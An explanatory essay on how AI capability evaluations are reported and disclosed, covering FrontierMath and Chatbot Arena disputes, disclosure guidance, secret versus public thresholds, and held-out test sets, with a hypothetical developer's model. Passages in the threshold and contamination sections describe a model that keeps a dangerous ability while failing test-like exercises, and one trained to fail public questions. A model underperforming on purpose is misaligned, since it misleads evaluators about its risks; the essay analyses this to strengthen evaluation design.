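Two scores on the same test may not be comparable if the testers used different methods. OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini gave two scores on FrontierMath, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. In a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone at Epoch AI wrote that they did not know what the higher score meant. It could have come from extra computing power, tools or a majority vote among many answers. A full description of OpenAI's elicitation methods would have explained the higher score.

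Such gaps matter more when scores inform safety decisions. Suppose a second institute gives a rival model one attempt at each of the same 40 exercises, and the model solves 6. This looks reassuring next to Heron's 13. But if the rival has a 15% chance on every exercise, it would solve about 32 with ten attempts. The institutes could compare methods privately, but readers who saw only the two scores would wrongly conclude that the rival was less capable.

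Replacing the test can also change a ranking. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its coding index. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, passing Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Readers who didn't know about the switch could have thought that OpenAI's product had improved.

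### Giving every developer the same notice

A developer that knows more about a test than its rivals do can prepare for it better. OpenAI commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's questions and, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, while other developers could see only a few samples. The review framework that the US government withheld from the public in 2026 raises a similar concern, since some developers may know more about it than others.

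The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10, while the researchers found none from academic labs. The scores of versions that a developer chose not to release stayed private.

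Picking the best of many versions can raise a score by luck alone. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was only noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer who keeps only the highest score benefits from that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

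Arena estimated a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The two figures are compatible, because more votes mean less noise. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests a larger effect but is less convincing. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary.

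Private testing also helps a developer choose between versions that really differ. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Arena sees this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, and a developer who submits only one version is less likely to find the one voters prefer.

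The two sides also disagree about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers raised Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on that leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing their own model less often than proprietary ones.

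Whether the arrangement was secret depends partly on how the policy was worded. Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, published under the company's earlier name, now includes that statement. Even when a rule is open to all developers, it mainly helps those who know about it. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's response for skipping over the scores that developers could leave unpublished.

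Arena has since changed some of its practices. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several versions privately and gives the results only to that developer. But it labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes in method, such as the switch in October 2026 from simple rules to an AI judge for deciding whether an agent's command had failed.

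### Stating the assumptions behind a test

A published plan may still omit the reasoning that connects the test to the conclusion. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should have to state and defend that reasoning. For an existing model, developers would have to show, for instance, that the testers have thought of every serious threat.

Predictions about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough in training for someone to act. Under the proposal, outside experts would assess the published justification for each assumption, and development would have to stop if the justification was inadequate or the tests revealed unacceptable danger.

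Tarn might have to state that nobody could use Heron to break into a water company without the skills that the exercises test. An engineer at a water company might reply that an attacker could get a password by phoning an employee, and that Heron could write the script for the call. The institute's hacking specialists may not have thought of this.

Barnett and Thiergart partly concede that the proposal is hard to put into practice. They think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would therefore stop much of frontier AI development, while loose enforcement would produce documents that give little assurance. The paper also does not explain how reviewers should decide that an assumption holds "with very high probability".

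The proposal's exception for unsafe disclosures is another weakness. Outsiders looking for a missing threat would need the list of threats the developer considered, but the developer may have good reason to withhold much of it. Outside experts could examine the list in confidence, and the paper gives no evidence that public scrutiny would find anything those experts had missed.

### Checking advance statements against conduct

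Under Belfield's proposal, a company would name the testers and say how much time they will have. Before training, it would also state when training will start and end, how much computing power it will use and how capable it expects the model to be. Some of this information would go only to trusted bodies such as governments.

Outsiders could check these statements in two ways. First, they could check whether the computing power, training time and amount of data roughly fit the predicted capability, and ask questions if they didn't. Later, they could compare the promised testing time with the time the institute got. If Tarn had promised five weeks and the institute got two, Tarn would have to explain why. Belfield expects the extra work to be small, because companies already have this information.

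The comparison works only for specific promises about facts outsiders can see. If Tarn promised "appropriate external testing", no one could show that it had broken its word. It could also promise only two weeks of testing and keep that promise, and five weeks of bad testing would still satisfy a promise of five weeks. If Tarn also writes the final report, outsiders are comparing two statements by the same company unless the institute confirms the report.

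Honest companies also change their plans when training brings surprises, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of bad faith. The check on predicted capability is even rougher, because a model's ability depends on training methods as well as computing power. Belfield acknowledges that companies may regard dates and computing power as commercially sensitive, but does not say how to weigh this against the public benefit. The paper also gives no example of an advance statement that later exposed a company's failure.

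### What secrecy has in its favour

Publication achieves little if nobody reads the plan closely. Developers widely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months before OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. The audit took resources that few readers have. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks to find the ones the model often failed, then had at least six engineers review each of those. AI auditors are reducing the resources such checks take, but outsiders can run them only on tests they can see.

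Publication can also turn a poor test into a standard, as happened with SWE-bench Verified despite its broken tasks. If the institute published Heron's threshold of 10 exercises out of 40, other developers might adopt it as the accepted limit, even though it was a judgement about one test. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent this, since OpenAI announced scores on FrontierMath although almost all of its problems were private.

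A confidential expert review may find more errors than open publication because the reviewers can see everything, including the test items and the model's logs, and are paid to look. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath shows that private review can work. But three experts independently reviewed each SWE-bench problem before OpenAI chose the 500 for SWE-bench Verified, and they still missed dozens of broken tasks.

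Confidentiality also limits who can discuss a problem. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recently reviewed the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems. One of its staff writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for months only a tiny group could see and discuss all the information from the companies. When a wider range of colleagues joined, they raised many new considerations. In a separate exercise, one METR employee had to keep the work secret from their own manager for three weeks. The post gives one insider's view and argues for much more openness.

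### Evidence that would settle the dispute

None of these audits compared open publication with confidential review on the same test. Researchers could make that comparison using retired tests whose contents are no longer dangerous. They would plant known errors in each test, publish some tests, and give the others to small expert panels under confidentiality. Both groups would need the same budget, perhaps with the public share paid as rewards for errors found, because otherwise the experiment might only show that people find more errors when they are paid. The researchers would then record how many planted errors each group found, how many false alarms it raised, and how long it took.

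Giving both groups the same test would also make it possible to estimate how many real errors remain. If the public finds 12, the panel finds 15 and 9 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. Together the groups have found 18, so about 2 remain. This assumes the groups search independently and all errors are equally easy to find. If both groups tend to find the obvious ones, the true number is higher. A small overlap would be a reason to use both kinds of review. If the panel found nearly everything, the case for publishing test items would be weaker.

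A panel that is good at finding errors might still not object to a changed threshold. Institutes could help test this by publishing their old private plans alongside the final reports. Researchers could then count how often the rules changed after the results came in, and check whether the changes favoured releasing the model. To find out whether publication turns poor tests into standards, researchers could track how often other developers copy a published threshold, and whether those developers drop it when someone finds a fault.

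## Deciding what to disclose, part by part

A leaked exercise can spoil Heron's score, but nobody can train a model on the date when testing starts. The parts of a plan differ so much that whoever decides about disclosure should take them one at a time. Four questions cover most of what matters about each part:

1. What could an outsider check with it?
2. What could a developer train on with it?
3. What could an attacker do with it?
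4. Would a summary or a sample serve the outsider nearly as well?

A part of the plan should be public if an outsider could use it to check something and neither a developer nor an attacker would gain from it. Heron's timetable clearly meets this test. If a developer or an attacker would gain, the fourth question applies. If a summary would do, the public can have it while the original goes to a trusted reviewer, who confirms that the summary is fair. If no summary would do, someone has to weigh the benefit of publishing the part against the harm, and the reviewer should get the original either way.

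When a plan is agreed in advance, the second question is mainly about rivals who will face the same test, because Tarn already knows most of what is in it.

Elicitation is harder to decide on than the timetable. An outsider who knows how hard the testers tried can judge whether a low score means that Heron is weak. But a rival could use the testers' prompts to practise, and an attacker could use them to draw out more of Heron's capabilities after its release. The outsider doesn't need the exact prompts, because a summary of the tools, the computing budget and the two weeks of work would show most of what matters. A reviewer could read the prompts and report whether they were good.

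Two checks remain after the four questions. The first is whether disclosure would stop being harmful at some point, because a part that would help a developer prepare may be harmless once the test is over. The second is whether the public parts, read together, reveal the withheld ones. The institute could ask a specialist who has never seen the plan to read the public version and guess what is missing. If the guess is close, the public parts reveal too much, even though each looked safe by itself.

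### Published guidance on reporting tests

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, wrote the broadest guide, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, for a series by members of the international network of testing institutes. Under the guide, transparency is the default, and evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest matter for a pre-agreed plan because readers will want to know who paid the reviewer and what the reviewer could lose by displeasing the developer.

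ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can have more sensitive details under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including weaknesses in their models, so that they can fix those weaknesses.

The guide also names three kinds of material to withhold, and it suggests something to publish in place of each:

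- Some datasets contain dangerous knowledge, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can describe how they built and checked the dataset and perhaps write artificial examples.
- Findings from attacks on a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for other attackers. Evaluators can describe the set-up in general terms, after working out what a reader could infer from the description.
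- Test items lose their value if developers train on them. Evaluators can release some and hold back the rest, though the guide leaves open how many.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, starts from the opposite presumption. Its *Issue Brief* sets out disclosure tiers for biological safety tests and allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The public tier includes the research question, the general field of biology, an outline of the method, the expertise of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also includes one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

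The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. They can see the full threat scenarios, the detailed methods and the techniques that testers used to strengthen the model. The third tier covers training data, private datasets and the weaknesses of specific models, which only those responsible for managing the risk should see. A weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

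The experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether to disclose elicitation techniques. Many wanted testers to publish them, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum's brief suggests publishing a rough description instead, such as how many hours the testers spent or whether they gave the model tools.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, human performance for comparison, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can still meet the criterion by showing the detail to an independent third party and printing that party's statement in the report. That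 makes the standard stricter than the Forum's tiers, under which a developer can withhold a detail from the public without anyone vouching for it. But the standard measures only how well a report describes a test, so a thorough report on a bad test would score well.

In the United States, NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff, with one of its three parts covering how to analyse and report results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators state the statistical uncertainty, share details and data, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. The draft also lists releasing transcripts, the full records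 of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety. They had used an AI auditor to read transcripts from a simulated customer service test, and it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Final scores would not have shown this. The argument is convincing for customer service, but transcripts from a biology or hacking test contain the questions and possibly a dangerous answer to each. Releasing them would publish what the Canadian guide tells evaluators to withhold. Releasing results by item number carries much less risk. NIST has since opened another draft, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, for comment until 22 February 2027.

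### What three companies left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers rated most tests separately, and all three then resolved any disagreements. They also sent their ratings to the companies, which could object.

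Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met. But no single report came close to combining the best practices of all three. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result was 11 of 23 for the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. A company could therefore improve its reports a good deal by copying what its competitors already publish.

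No report met the other seven criteria, three of which matter especially for a plan: giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The report on Claude Opus 4, for example, described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" so briefly that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the dangerous details removed, which would carry little risk of contamination.

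Small omissions can hide real changes in a model's ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question. This suggested that o3 was no better. When the test's makers used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A plan that promises only "a virology test" leaves the company free to use either version.

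Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The human scores for one of these tests came from a harder version, so that comparison is rough. Readers who had only DeepMind's report could see that Gemini was improving but couldn't tell that it had reached expert level.

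These reports are now more than a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The reports also don't show why all three companies omitted the same things. The companies may have left them out for security or commercial reasons, or because nobody thought to include them.

### From reports to plans

Despite their different starting points, the guides all support publishing the purpose of a test and an outline of its method, and none supports publishing a dataset of dangerous answers. They differ most over elicitation. The Forum puts the techniques in its second tier, while STREAM requires a sufficient public description or a third party's statement. They also differ over examples. STREAM calls for an example from the test itself with a response, while the Canadian guide suggests artificial ones. A real example shows how hard the test is, but using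 an artificial one means the institute doesn't have to reveal any test items.

Most of this advice is about reports of finished tests, and some of it changes when applied to a plan. Eight of the 18 entries in the Forum's tiers depend on the results. For instance, the evaluator might not name a model that turns out to have a dangerous weakness. Tarn has no results when it signs its plan in March.

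Tarn would do better to treat sensitive details the same way whatever the evaluation finds. It could promise always to publish the total score and the resulting decision, and always to give reviewers the scores for each type of attack. If Tarn instead promised to publish certain details only if Heron proved harmless, readers who knew about the promise would learn from Tarn's silence that Heron is dangerous. If readers didn't know about it, Tarn could withhold embarrassing results and cite security.

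Some experts consulted by the Forum argue for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. There is less to hide in that case, and the claim needs outside scrutiny. To allow for this, the plan can list the extra details that Tarn must publish if it relies on an inability argument. Omitting those details would still suggest that Heron has the ability, but Tarn would have to disclose that anyway by reporting Heron's score.

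A plan also needs a different order of access from the Forum's tiers. The third tier lets developers see private datasets, which makes sense when they test their own models. But in Heron's test, the institute has to hide the final exercises from Tarn above all. An outside reviewer can safely see them, so the reviewer should get more than the developer before the test. Afterward, Tarn may need to see the weaknesses the institute found, as the Canadian guide advises, but it can often fix them without seeing every exercise.

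Some parts of a report exist long before the report itself, but others, such as the final prompts, don't exist when the parties sign the plan. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to decide what they are testing for before they develop or run a test, and to refer to that decision in their reports. Publishing the decision when the parties sign the plan has almost no downside. For prompts and scoring rules that evaluators refine as they go, the network recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. Evaluators can publish this record with the results.

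### Separate choices about design and content

Truong and colleagues chart benchmarks on two axes. One axis shows how open the design is, meaning the ability a test should measure and the evidence that it does. The other shows how open the content is, including the questions, answers and scoring rules. A benchmark can be more open on one axis than on the other, as these examples show.

| Test | Design | Content |
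|---|---|---|
| HELM, Stanford University's broad set of tests for language models | Open, with documentation of 42 scenarios and 7 kinds of measurement | Open, except for some medical items withheld to protect patients |
| SAT, the American college admission test | Open, with specifications and studies of how well it predicts grades | Hidden while in use |
| NIST's face recognition test | Partly open, with published protocols but few details of specific tasks | Hidden, often even after the test |
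| Chatbot Arena | Partly open, with a public ranking method | Fairly well hidden, because users keep writing new prompts |
| SEAL, a set of tests from the data company Scale AI | Mostly hidden beyond broad categories | Hidden |

Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design but hiding its content. HELM publishes both, so developers can train on its questions. SEAL prevents this by hiding its questions, but outsiders then have to trust Scale AI, which runs SEAL and also sells training data to developers. That data might resemble SEAL's tests, which would favour Scale AI's customers.

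None of these tests has both public content and a secret design. A secret plan would end up with that combination if its exercises leaked. Developers could then train on the exercises, while outsiders still wouldn't know what the score was supposed to show.

The chart has no axis for who can see the hidden content. FrontierMath would sit close to the recommended corner, even though OpenAI could see most of its problems and other developers could not. A plan needs separate entries for what the developer, the public and the reviewers can see.

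Some people reject the compromise. Truong and colleagues describe one camp that wants everything public and would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Another camp thinks models can memorise so much that only secrecy keeps a score meaningful, even if nobody can reproduce it. The first approach is expensive for tests like Heron's, because experts must write each exercise, and it does nothing about dangerous content. The second doesn't account for the errors that outsiders find.

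### Whether to publish thresholds

The hardest decision is whether to disclose thresholds. Truong and colleagues count scoring thresholds as content and would withhold them. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish, before testing, examples of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. The US government has classified the benchmark that determines which models its 2026 order covers.

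A developer who knows a threshold can aim just below it, which is the argument for hiding it. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an employer rewards a worker for several kinds of performance but hides how much each counts, so the worker has to put effort into all of them. Hiding the weights can work better than the best scheme that discloses them if the worker dislikes risk and knows more about their own strengths than the employer does. A developer facing several safety tests is in a similar position to the worker.

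This argument supports hiding the threshold from the developer. Tarn agreed to the threshold of 10 exercises, so keeping it from the public would not stop Tarn from aiming for 9. To prevent that, the institute would have to draw the threshold at random from a range such as 7 to 13 and tell Tarn only the range. A model that always scored 9 would then reach the threshold in three of the seven possible draws, and Tarn could be sure of staying below it only if the model scored 6 or less. But this part of the plan would no longer be fully agreed in advance. Two companies with the same score might also face different decisions because of a random draw, which would be hard to defend.

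Aiming just below a threshold is hard when the test is short and the developer can't see the items. Suppose Tarn trains Heron to have a 22.5% chance of solving each exercise within its ten attempts, so that it solves 9 on average. If the exercises are independent, Heron will still solve 10 or more about 41% of the time by chance. To get that risk below 5%, Tarn would have to aim for an average between 5 and 6. A longer test makes aiming easier. With 400 exercises and a threshold of 100, a model with the same ability would cross the threshold only about 13% of the time.

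How Tarn lowers the score also matters. The threshold has worked as intended if Tarn removes hacking knowledge from the training data and Heron really becomes less able to help attackers. But if Heron keeps the ability and only fails exercises that look like the test, the threshold has made things worse by rewarding concealment. A secret threshold discourages both responses, while an open one works best when the testers have good ways to detect deliberate failure.

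The argument for publishing the threshold is that neither side could then change or ignore it without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can also dispute the number. For example, a security specialist might object that a tool that solves 8 of these exercises is already useful to criminals.

Publication can also expose an ambiguity that both sides have missed. A plan that requires only a result "below 10" leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to the score alone or to its whole confidence interval, the range of scores one would expect from similar sets of questions. ISED recommends reporting this interval and gives the example of a score of 83% on 100 questions, with a range of 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation gives a range of about 5 to 15 for a score of 9 out of 40. Heron passes with that score if Tarn may compare the score alone with the threshold, but if the whole range has to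 be below 10, Heron can solve at most 4 exercises.

Reed and colleagues propose a softer version, in which the published thresholds are not binding. Companies often weigh many kinds of evidence together, and a rigid rule could force a bad decision if a test is faulty. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic has published thresholds for individual tests. Non-binding thresholds make it harder for outsiders to hold a company accountable, because the company can say that its interpretation has changed, but it still has to say so publicly and explain why.

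On balance, a threshold that the developer already knows should be public. Other developers facing the same test could aim at the published number, so the institute has reason to set their thresholds separately. If the institute hides a threshold from Tarn, it should give the number to a third party before the test and publish it with the results.

### A biology plan divided into parts

Suppose Tarn and the institute also agree on a biology test for Heron. Each of its 120 written questions describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong, and the model must find the fault. Ninety questions concern ordinary techniques and 30 concern dangerous viruses. Trained biologists get 60 right. If Heron reaches 45 correct answers, Tarn must strengthen its safeguards, and if it reaches 60, Tarn must also delay release.

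In the table, "reviewers only" means the institute and a trusted outside reviewer can see the material, which may become public after the institute retires the test. "Never released" material stays private even then, although the reviewer can inspect it at the institute. The third column covers only what Tarn knows before testing.

| Part of the plan | Who sees it and when | Does Tarn know it? | Reason |
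|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to find out whether Heron could help someone with a biology degree to do dangerous laboratory work | Public before testing | Yes | Outsiders can point out dangers that the plan ignores. The broad purpose gives an attacker no useful detail. |
| Full threat scenario, including the viruses and the steps at which people usually fail | Never released | Yes, a few vetted staff | A list of obstacles would show an attacker which problems to solve, and this danger has no end date. |
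| Number of questions and answer format | Public before testing | Yes | The format can change the score, and readers need it to compare models. |
| How experts wrote and checked the questions | Public before testing | Yes | Outsiders can judge the quality of the test without seeing the questions. |
| One example question about a harmless technique, which does not count towards the score | Public before testing | Yes | It shows what kind of reasoning the test needs and costs no scored items. |
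| Number of questions on each topic | Public with the results | No | Tarn or a rival could use it to prepare. Afterwards it shows readers what the test covered. |
| The 90 questions about ordinary techniques, with answers | Reviewers only | No | Developers could train on them, but this reason lapses when the institute retires the test. |
| The 30 questions about dangerous viruses, with answers | Never released | No | The answers would remain useful to an attacker. |
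| Outline of elicitation: tools, hours of work, computing budget and use of a version that does not refuse | Public before testing | Yes | Outsiders can judge whether the testers plan to try hard enough. |
| Exact prompts and methods of further training | Reviewers only | No | They could help attackers get more out of the released model. |
| Scoring rule, thresholds and treatment of uncertainty | Public before testing | Yes | Tarn knows them already, and publication makes them hard to change. |
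| Timetable, funding and who decides | Public before testing | Yes | Outsiders can check conduct against promises and look for conflicts of interest. |
| Names of the people who wrote the questions | Public with the results, if they agree | No | Readers can look for conflicts of interest. Earlier publication could expose the writers to pressure to reveal questions. |
| Record of changes to the plan | Public with the results, with sensitive details removed | Only changes that need its agreement | Readers can see whether a change favoured release. |

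Several of these entries are debatable. The Forum would keep full threat scenarios within trusted networks, or mostly private if the threat were severe enough. The table uses the more cautious option because the scenario names particular viruses. Someone who thinks published scientific papers already contain the same information might move the scenario to "reviewers only" and release a shortened version later. Laws that require publication or allow a company to remove sensitive passages could also change an entry.

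The example question is also a compromise. It concerns a harmless technique, so it may be easier than the questions about viruses, and the public might conclude that the whole test is easy. The outside reviewer should state how the example compares with the scored questions. The institute could also report how many of the biologists answered the example correctly.

The table requires Tarn to publish the total, the decision and any change to the rules whether Heron gets 20 or 70 answers right, so Tarn can't decide after the test how much to disclose. In both cases, scores on the 30 dangerous questions go to the reviewer instead of being published, because a public breakdown might show attackers that Heron is especially good at one kind of dangerous work.

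### Signs of a bad division

A public summary is useful only if some result could contradict it. "Experts will test Heron thoroughly for biological risks, and Tarn will act on any concerning findings" would remain true whether Heron got 5 questions right or 115, and whether the testers had two days or five weeks. "At 45 correct answers out of 120, Tarn will strengthen Heron's safeguards before release" would be false if Heron got 45 right and Tarn released it without stronger safeguards. The institute can test a draft summary by inventing a few outcomes that ought to embarrass Tarn and checking whether any of them would contradict the summary.

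The stated reason for withholding a part should apply to the people it is withheld from. If Tarn has had the scoring rules since March, "to prevent training on the test" doesn't explain why the public can't see them. It is also suspicious if a company gives "security" as the reason for every withheld part, including its timetable and its reviewer's name, because the four questions should produce different reasons for different parts.

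A plan can also look more open than it is when the company publishes only the easy parts. Tarn might release twenty pages on how experts wrote the questions but leave out the rule for deciding what happens when Heron passes 45. Neither the page count nor the share of criteria met would show how much that omission matters. In the comparison of company reports, a human comparison score and a statement of what would change the company's conclusion each counted as one criterion, but outsiders could learn what the company had committed to do only from the second.

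Timing can also reveal a bad division. If Tarn doesn't say which parts are secret until it has seen Heron's score, readers can't tell whether it is protecting the test or hiding the result. The plan should specify from the start who will see each part and when. It should also set a date or an event for reconsidering any part that only reviewers can see. Without that, the 90 ordinary questions could remain secret for years after every strong model can answer them.

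The worst case is a withheld part that only the company and the institute have seen. If the public summary describes that part too favorably, they may both have little reason to say so. An outside reviewer can point it out only if the plan lets the reviewer publish a disagreement without Tarn's permission.

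## Building and guarding a held-out test set

In the biology plan, only reviewers may see the 90 questions about ordinary techniques until the institute retires them. But the questions may not stay secret, because every test sends them to a model that usually runs on its developer's computers.

Suppose the institute also wants a larger bank of written questions about computer security to use on Heron, later versions of Heron and other companies' models. It plans to publish some of the questions and hold out the rest.

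### Writing and dividing the questions

The institute wants 600 questions, so it should write perhaps 800. Reviewers will reject some for wrong or ambiguous answers, and others will leak and need replacing. A few will have published answers that their writers didn't know about. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint, and keeping the problem secret couldn't have prevented the shortcut.

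After the checks, a computer should assign the questions to the public and private sets at random. Staff who chose by hand might publish the clearest questions, or the ones they value least. The computer can divide each topic and difficulty level separately, so that neither set gets most of the hard questions on a topic such as network security. Questions that describe the same flaw in different words should go in the same set, because otherwise a public question could reveal a private one.

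If some questions are too dangerous to publish, the institute can't randomly divide the whole bank. It can instead divide only the harmless questions at random and use only those to check for contamination. For the biology test, it could write another 90 questions about ordinary techniques, bringing the total to 180, and publish a random half of them. It would keep the 30 questions about dangerous viruses private and leave them out of the comparison.

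There is no agreement on how many questions to publish, but ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test will substantially reduce the risk of contamination. The second version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard, had about ten public tasks for every private one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes reversing that balance and using the public set only to demonstrate the format.

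### Comparing the two scores

A model that has learned the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Suppose a model gets 83% of 300 public questions right and 75% of 300 private ones. The gap of 8 points could be a sign of contamination, or the public half could have turned out slightly easier by luck. The standard error, which measures how much chance would typically move the gap, is

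√(0.83 × 0.17 / 300 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 6.5 points, on each side of the gap, so it runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. With only 100 private questions, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the interval would run from about −1.5 to 17.5 points. That range includes zero, so the same gap could plausibly be luck. With 40 private questions, the same number as Heron's final exercises, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before the interval excluded zero.

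The two sets can differ in size. If the institute published 150 of its 600 questions and held out 450, an 8-point gap would have an interval of about 0.8 to 15.2. Developers would have half as many examples to train on as with an even split, and the institute would lose little of its ability to detect contamination.

These intervals account for chance differences between randomly divided sets, but not for differences in how the sets were written or chosen. In the first version of ARC-AGI, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A system that had never seen either set would therefore tend to do better on the public tasks and look contaminated.

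Older models help separate the two explanations. A model that finished training before the institute published anything can't have learned the public questions. If it scores 70% on the public set and 69% on the private one, the sets are probably about equally hard, and the newer model's 8-point gap is suspicious. If it scores 70% and 62%, the public set is probably easier, which alone could explain the newer model's gap.

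The institute should try several older models, because one model's gap is uncertain. The models must also get a fair share of the questions right, since a model that fails nearly everything will show no gap even if one set is much harder. Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the best choice because the institute can run them on its own computers without revealing the private questions.

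A gap between a model's scores on exposed and held-out problems can be hard to interpret, as FrontierMath shows. OpenAI funded the test and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, along with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI can see (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out ones (50%), the opposite of the gap we would expect if OpenAI had trained on the problems it can see. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% and 55%, respectively.

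Epoch AI correctly sees no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, but the held-out problems may be easier. If the two sets were equally hard, an exact test gives only about a 3% chance of a difference that extreme. Easier held-out problems could also hide contamination. Even if training on the 28 problems had raised a model's score on them by 20 points, the model might still do better on the 20 held-out problems. Scores from companies that can't see either set would help show whether the held-out problems are easier. The figures also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

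In the easier Tiers 1–3, the gap is reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it lacks. The interval for this 10-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with no contamination and with a great deal of it.

Scores on the public and hidden sets can also differ because testers run the two sets differently. A puzzle solver that uses OpenAI's models scored 76.1% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks and 72.9% on a hidden set. Its developer notes in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) that the hidden test used a mode in which OpenAI keeps no data, which disables the model's tools. OpenAI's service was also unstable during the run. Even without these differences, a 3-point gap would mean little, because the hidden set has only 120 tasks and the margin of error on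 that score alone is about 8 points either way.

Even a well-measured gap reveals only some kinds of contamination. If the private questions have leaked too, both scores rise and the gap may vanish. Practice on reworded public questions can have the same effect, as in the MuSR experiment. In a test of dangerous abilities, the institute should also check whether the public score is lower than the private one, in case Tarn has trained Heron to refuse or fail the public questions.

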